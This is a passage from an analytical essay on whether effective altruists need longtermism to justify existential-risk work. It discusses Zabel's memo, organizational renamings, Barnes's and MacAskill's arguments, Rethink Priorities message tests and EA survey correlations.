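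Thorstad's argument weakens the case for minimal and expansive longtermism in different ways. Minimal longtermism depends on a few large risks, so its central example is weaker if the future stays dangerous. An expansive longtermist could turn to other ways of improving the future, but those are also less valuable if the future is short. Alexandrie and Eden's result weakens the minimal version but may help the expansive one, because it implies that ordinary work such as saving children's lives can also have permanent effects. A longtermist persuaded by their result might donate to the same malaria charity as someone who doesn't consider the far future.

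## What has the disagreement changed in the effective altruism community?

If the two views recommend much the same work for now, the people who recruit for that work could stop arguing about the far future. Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded efforts to bring more people into longtermist work, proposed something close to this in a July 2022 memo for people attending a retreat. She published a version of the memo the following June as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), presenting it as her own view and not the foundation's. In it, she wrote that helping humanity through the arrival of powerful new technologies was probably the most important thing anyone could do, and that her belief in this no longer depended on effective altruism or longtermism.

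Most people in Zabel's circle had taken up effective altruism first, then accepted arguments about the size of the future, and only then turned to existential risks from AI or pandemics. Zabel asked what they would do if they woke up with no memory of this and learned only that these dangers might be close. She doubted that they would invent longtermism as the best way to tell others. She thought they would say that you and the people you love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology, and that it is good and noble to prevent this.

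She thought the long route had made more sense ten years earlier, when the dangers seemed further off. Since then AI had advanced quickly, and COVID-19 had shown that respected institutions could handle a pandemic badly. The long route also put off people who found it too philosophical. People with no interest in effective altruism do much of the good in global health and farm animal welfare, so she expected such people could contribute to existential-risk work too.

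Zabel gave the main counterargument herself. She knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biosecurity who had come only because of existential risk (though this was less true by 2023), and surprisingly many who had come through effective altruism. She therefore proposed only a "medium-sized reallocation" of recruiting effort for a few years. She also warned that existential-risk work and longtermists' goals could diverge. For example, the welfare of conscious AI systems might turn out to matter more than keeping AI under control, and recruits motivated only by survival would then be less helpful.

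Zabel's memo is more convincing about recruiting than about priorities. Fear for one's family can be reason enough to start a career in reducing existential risk, even for someone who hasn't shown that the work does more good per dollar than bednets. But a foundation has to compare causes, and Zabel doesn't compare existential risk with bednets or animal welfare to show that it would still come first without longtermism.

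### New names for the same work

In 2023 her team changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy's *Longtermist EA movement-building team*, an older recruitment page, had described the team's focus as problems that could eliminate or drastically worsen "the future of sentient life". Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* instead refers to risks that "could endanger billions of people", though it still mentions protecting the future of civilization. By May 2025 the team had given away more than $440 million.

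When Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, it stopped calling his portfolio "near-termist" because the word wrongly suggested that his team didn't value future generations. It said his team differed from the longtermist one in giving more weight to evidence and track records. So the two teams disagreed partly about how much proof a grant needs, which wasn't clear from the old labels.

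Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When it announced the change, it split its capacity-building work between two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, but said that the team's members, structure and tasks had stayed the same. The name "Navigating Transformative AI" had recently replaced "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", partly because Open Philanthropy preferred to say what it was for rather than what it was against. Outside donors can now support one fund without the others. Someone who is afraid of dying in an AI disaster can therefore pay for AI safety through Coefficient Giving without taking any view about the far future.

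The career charity 80,000 Hours changed what it works on as well as how it describes the work. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people contribute to a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It gave as its reason that companies could plausibly build such AI by 2030. An early date makes AI more urgent both to longtermists and to people focused on the present, so the change is stronger evidence about the charity's AI forecasts than about whether it still needs longtermism.

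### What the new label leaves out

In November 2023, Barnes (2023) wrote in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that he was "mildly against" the move from longtermism to global catastrophic risks. He cited the renaming of Zabel's team and two other changes. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had made "reducing global catastrophic risks" the aim of one of its cause areas, and a "Longtermism Fund" had become the "Emerging Challenges Fund". Barnes guessed that public relations explained nearly all of this.

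He accepted that the new label would probably attract more money and people. But the label doesn't distinguish a disaster that kills 99% of people from one that kills everyone, and it leaves out attempts to improve the future if humanity survives. It also rests on the assumption that survival is good, which some longtermists doubt.

Barnes also worried about what would happen if the arguments changed. Suppose AI safety takes priority over animal welfare only if future people count, and the case for counting them fails. Someone who chose AI safety by comparing causes should then move to animal welfare, but someone who chose it because AI sounded frightening has never made that comparison and will probably stay. A commenter on Zabel's memo raised a similar worry about the movement's history, suggesting that if it had settled in the early 2010s on the simple message that the best charities are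 very effective, it might have taken much longer to make existential risk and powerful new technologies a top priority.

Several people whose decisions Barnes had questioned denied that public relations was the reason. Zabel replied that she had drafted her memo in the summer of 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major funder, had not yet collapsed and damaged the movement's reputation, so the date is fair evidence about her own motives, though not about everyone else's a year later. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, said that the charity wanted a category for donors with different reasons for giving, and would still include recommendations that make sense only to a longtermist. Speaking for himself, he found the wider move away from longtermism disappointing. The charity's approach answers Barnes's worry that longtermist projects would lose out, but it creates another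 problem, because a donor who wants to protect people now alive could end up funding a project that does little for those people.

A commenter named Vanessa, who does technical AI safety research, objected that talk of public relations made it sound as if everyone doing the work were a longtermist. She is not, and does the work because she, her children and everyone she knows could otherwise die. She would find a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people about as bad as extinction. When Barnes asked whether an impartial donor with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by giving to AI safety than to global health or animals, she said yes. Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project added that his group's rough calculations also favored preventing catastrophes over global health, even counting only the next ten years, though they had not yet included animals. The discussion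 of labels thus returned to the cost per life saved, for which estimates differ by a factor of 30 or more.

Stephen Clare, another commenter, suggested talking about "caring for future generations" instead. That phrase keeps the distinction between extinction and a disaster that humanity survives, and it sounds warmer than either of the other labels. It would not suit people like Vanessa, whose reasons don't depend on future generations.

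### Promoting the goal or the means

MacAskill had already defended talking about the future in his comment under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He gets nervous when people plan to promote something other than what they fundamentally care about, or a weaker version of what they care about. If campaigners who want to spare animals tell people to eat less meat for their health, some people will replace beef with chicken, and more animals will suffer because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow. His other example was the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s, which left many environmentalists hostile to one of the cleanest sources of energy. Similarly, people who join to avoid being killed by AI have no particular reason to help future generations once that danger passes, and some may want AI sooner for its benefits.

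He also advised people to promote the ideas they are least likely to abandon within ten years. For him that meant the milder form of longtermism, but he recognized that others are more confident that AI will be enormously important. He ended by recommending that the movement promote both ideas and see which caught on.

This is a good argument for someone whose goal is the long-term future, but it is much weaker for Vanessa, since preventing an AI catastrophe is close to being her goal. Even a longtermist has to weigh how long recruits will stay against how many there are. A message that brings in a thousand people for ten years produces more work than one that brings in a hundred for forty. One of MacAskill's examples was a decade of slower AI progress. No such slowdown has come in the four years since he wrote, so nobody has seen how these recruits would behave during one.

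One reply to MacAskill was that people must accept the arguments about AI before they will work on it, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. If half of all listeners accept that AI is dangerous, half accept that the far future matters greatly, and the two beliefs are independent, only a quarter will accept both. But longtermism lowers the level of risk that people have to believe in. Another commenter pointed out that, to a longtermist, AI would remain one of the most important problems even if the risk over 30 years were one in a thousand. An appeal to personal survival works only if the risk is perhaps 1% or more, and this commenter thought the arguments for such high numbers were usually brittle. For skeptics about AI, longtermism may therefore replace a hard premise with an easier one. A third commenter, who often talked to newcomers, found that they took longtermism seriously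 more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally.

### Is it honest to give someone else's reason?

Both sides appeal to honesty. Zabel felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while hoping that they would end up working on existential risk. Barnes thought it was probably wrong to persuade people with one reason while acting on another without saying so. A commenter on the memo had made a similar objection but thought recruiters could do it honestly by saying what they believed and explaining that they were appealing to people with other views. Alexander, who preferred to frame the issue as existential risk when talking to non-philosophers, also wrote that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

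You can honestly give someone a reason that isn't your own. A doctor who wants a patient to get vaccinated mainly to protect other people can still truthfully say that the vaccine will protect the patient. That would be dishonest if the doctor knew that the benefit to the patient was too small to justify the side effects. This is why Lifland's demand for an argument that works on the listener's own values matters. Speakers who believe that AI might kill their listeners can honestly say so, but they can honestly tell people who care only about those now alive that AI safety is the best use of their donation only if they think it beats bednets and animal welfare on those terms.

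A commenter who posts as Arepo made a related complaint about Zabel's pitch. Arepo argued that people who join to keep their families alive should care about nuclear war and pandemics that kill 90% of humanity, but might find that their new colleagues work almost entirely on AI and the rare pandemics that could kill everyone. Arepo thought the movement should either do more about the lesser catastrophes or say plainly which causes it puts first. The second option would take little effort, and other commenters on the memo wanted it for a different reason. One of them thought experienced professionals are more interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a general category.

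### The people longtermism has already recruited

Longtermist writing has a much longer record of recruiting people than the newer message does. One commenter under *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* strongly believed that longtermist writing had influenced most of the leading contributors to technical AI safety, and found it hard to explain how Open Philanthropy came to fund AI safety and biosecurity without it. It also seemed to the commenter that most people who think clearly about how strange the future could be are longtermists, and that this thinking makes their AI safety work more useful.

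Zabel agreed that longtermism had motivated many people, but she put the chance that it had also driven away many talented people with less taste for philosophy at somewhere between 10 and 40%. Nobody has a record of any people it drove away. By her account, recruiters had emphasized effective altruism for most of the previous decade, so most recruits would have come through effective altruism even if another message would have brought in twice as many. The record therefore shows that the longtermist message can work, but not how well another message would have done.

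### What message tests have found

MacAskill reported in 2022 that, in tests by Rethink Priorities, educated members of the public liked longtermism and existential risk about equally. The three most popular messages concerned preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, the chance that one's children or grandchildren will face a disaster, and a good future for their children in turn. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When people rated about ten dangers by how much governments should prepare for them, AI came last. MacAskill gave no sample sizes, and someone pointed out in a reply that two of the three winning messages are mostly about risk.

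In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, which reports three pilot studies, each with answers weighted to match the adult population.

| Participants | What they rated | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,400 in the US | Eight causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial wording | Controversial wordings were generally less popular, but made no difference for pandemics |
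| About 2,100 in the US | Ideas by name, by description, or by both | Longtermism did poorly in all three versions |
| About 1,200 in the UK | Ideas and causes, with names and descriptions | AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction did best, and longtermism did worst |

On the British study's scale from 1 to 7, AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. A randomly chosen participant had about a 78% chance of preferring AI safety to longtermism. Longtermism's average was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants liked it mildly overall. It also came last when participants said what they wanted to learn more about, though younger participants liked it more than older ones did.

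These results favor the new labels, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The description of longtermism stated an abstract moral view about effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. People may prefer concrete dangers to abstract principles. Rethink Priorities warns that other wordings might change the results, and the messages about grandchildren in its earlier tests suggest that concern for the future can be popular when it sounds familiar.

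The studies also didn't test the pitch that Zabel, Nanda and Alexander recommend, which is that you and everyone you know might die. The closest wordings were the controversial ones in the first study, which mentioned human extinction from AI and the destruction of humanity by pandemics. Mentioning destruction didn't make pandemic work less popular, perhaps because COVID-19 had made such warnings seem less alarmist.

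Insiders have been poor judges of such questions. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of its comparisons, and four of the forecasts were wrong. Traders wrongly expected the British public to like effective giving and effective altruism more than AI safety, pandemic preparedness or catastrophic risk reduction. They correctly predicted that Americans would prefer the term "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

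A message's popularity is also a poor guide to how many people will change career because of it. Suppose that 60% of people like one message and one in 100,000 of those changes career because of it, while only 30% like another message but one in 20,000 of those changes career. Out of a million listeners, six would change career because of the more popular message and 15 because of the less popular one. A test with 2,000 people would measure the difference in popularity well, but it would almost certainly include nobody who changed career.

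Rethink Priorities planned to show each person one version of a realistic advertisement and measure their interest in joining a mailing list. That would be better evidence than a rating, but joining a list is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career. A stronger test would randomly assign introductory courses to start with longtermism or with the danger to people now alive, and follow the students for several years. It would also show whether the two groups act differently when the evidence changes, which is what worried MacAskill and Barnes.

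### Do longtermists and AI safety supporters overlap?

Surveys of effective altruists show a clear link between longtermism and support for AI safety, and much weaker links with some other existential-risk work. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, analyzed about 3,000 responses from 2022. Forty-six percent of respondents agreed that our effect on the very long-term future is "the most important consideration" in doing good, while 37% disagreed. Agreement correlated at 0.457 with how far people rated AI, biosecurity and other existential risks above global poverty and mental health. That is fairly strong for a survey, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those ratings.

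The latest edition, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), had about 1,850 responses. People who agreed with the statement tended to rate AI risk higher, and global health and climate change lower. Agreement was only weakly related to support for biosecurity and nuclear security. Support for animal welfare depended more on whether respondents thought ants could feel anything. AI risk and global health tied for first place overall, with 35% and 30% of respondents, respectively, calling them the top priority.

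The biosecurity result is what we would expect if the case for pandemic defenses persuades people whether or not they care about the far future. But it could also arise because many respondents gave similar ratings, which leaves less variation for any belief to explain. Almost half called biosecurity a near-top priority.

The surveys also measure a demanding form of longtermism, which holds that the future is the most important consideration. Someone who accepts MacAskill's milder definition, that the future is *a* key priority, could reasonably disagree with this. Many of the 37% who disagreed might still put existential risk first because they give future people some weight.

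The correlation also doesn't show that longtermism causes support for AI safety. In the 2022 survey, comfort with projects that have a small chance of a very large effect predicted people's priorities about as well as longtermism did. David Moss, who worked on both surveys, thinks the division has more to do with attitudes to evidence than with attitudes to the future. Highly engaged members are also more likely both to agree with longtermism and to favor AI safety, perhaps because they have spent years among people who hold both views. A commenter cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy provided 72% of the money for building the community and gave most of that to longtermist efforts, so the survey may partly reflect what funders chose to support.

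Between 2022 and 2024, the average rating of AI risk rose while agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The fall is tiny, but it suggests that something other than longtermism, such as the rapid progress of AI, was increasing support for AI safety.

A reader asked why anyone would class AI risk as a longtermist cause. Someone replying on behalf of the survey noted that people who rated AI safety highly also gave much more of an imaginary budget to "longtermist" work. We can't infer their motives from this, because the full label was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". A person like Vanessa, who wants to stop AI from killing her children, would also have had to put the money there.

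Even a strong correlation between longtermism and support for AI safety can't settle whether longtermism is a crux. Suppose a community has 50 longtermists, 40 of whom put AI safety first, and 50 other people, 20 of whom do. The correlation is about 0.4, close to the one in the 2022 survey, but a third of the people who put AI safety first are not longtermists. If the other 40 gave up longtermism, they might all still put AI safety first because they expect AI to arrive soon, or they might all switch to animal welfare. The correlation today would be the same in either case.

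To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they would do if they stopped believing in longtermism. A supplementary survey of about 600 community members in the winter of 2023–24 included a similar question about causes. About 57% thought they would probably have joined the movement even if it had done little about the causes that interested them most at the time, while 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. People don't always predict such things about themselves well, as Lempel found when he reconsidered his tweet about a world that would end in 1,000 years. But a similar question about longtermism, unlike questions about whether people agree with it, would at least address whether their decisions depend on it.
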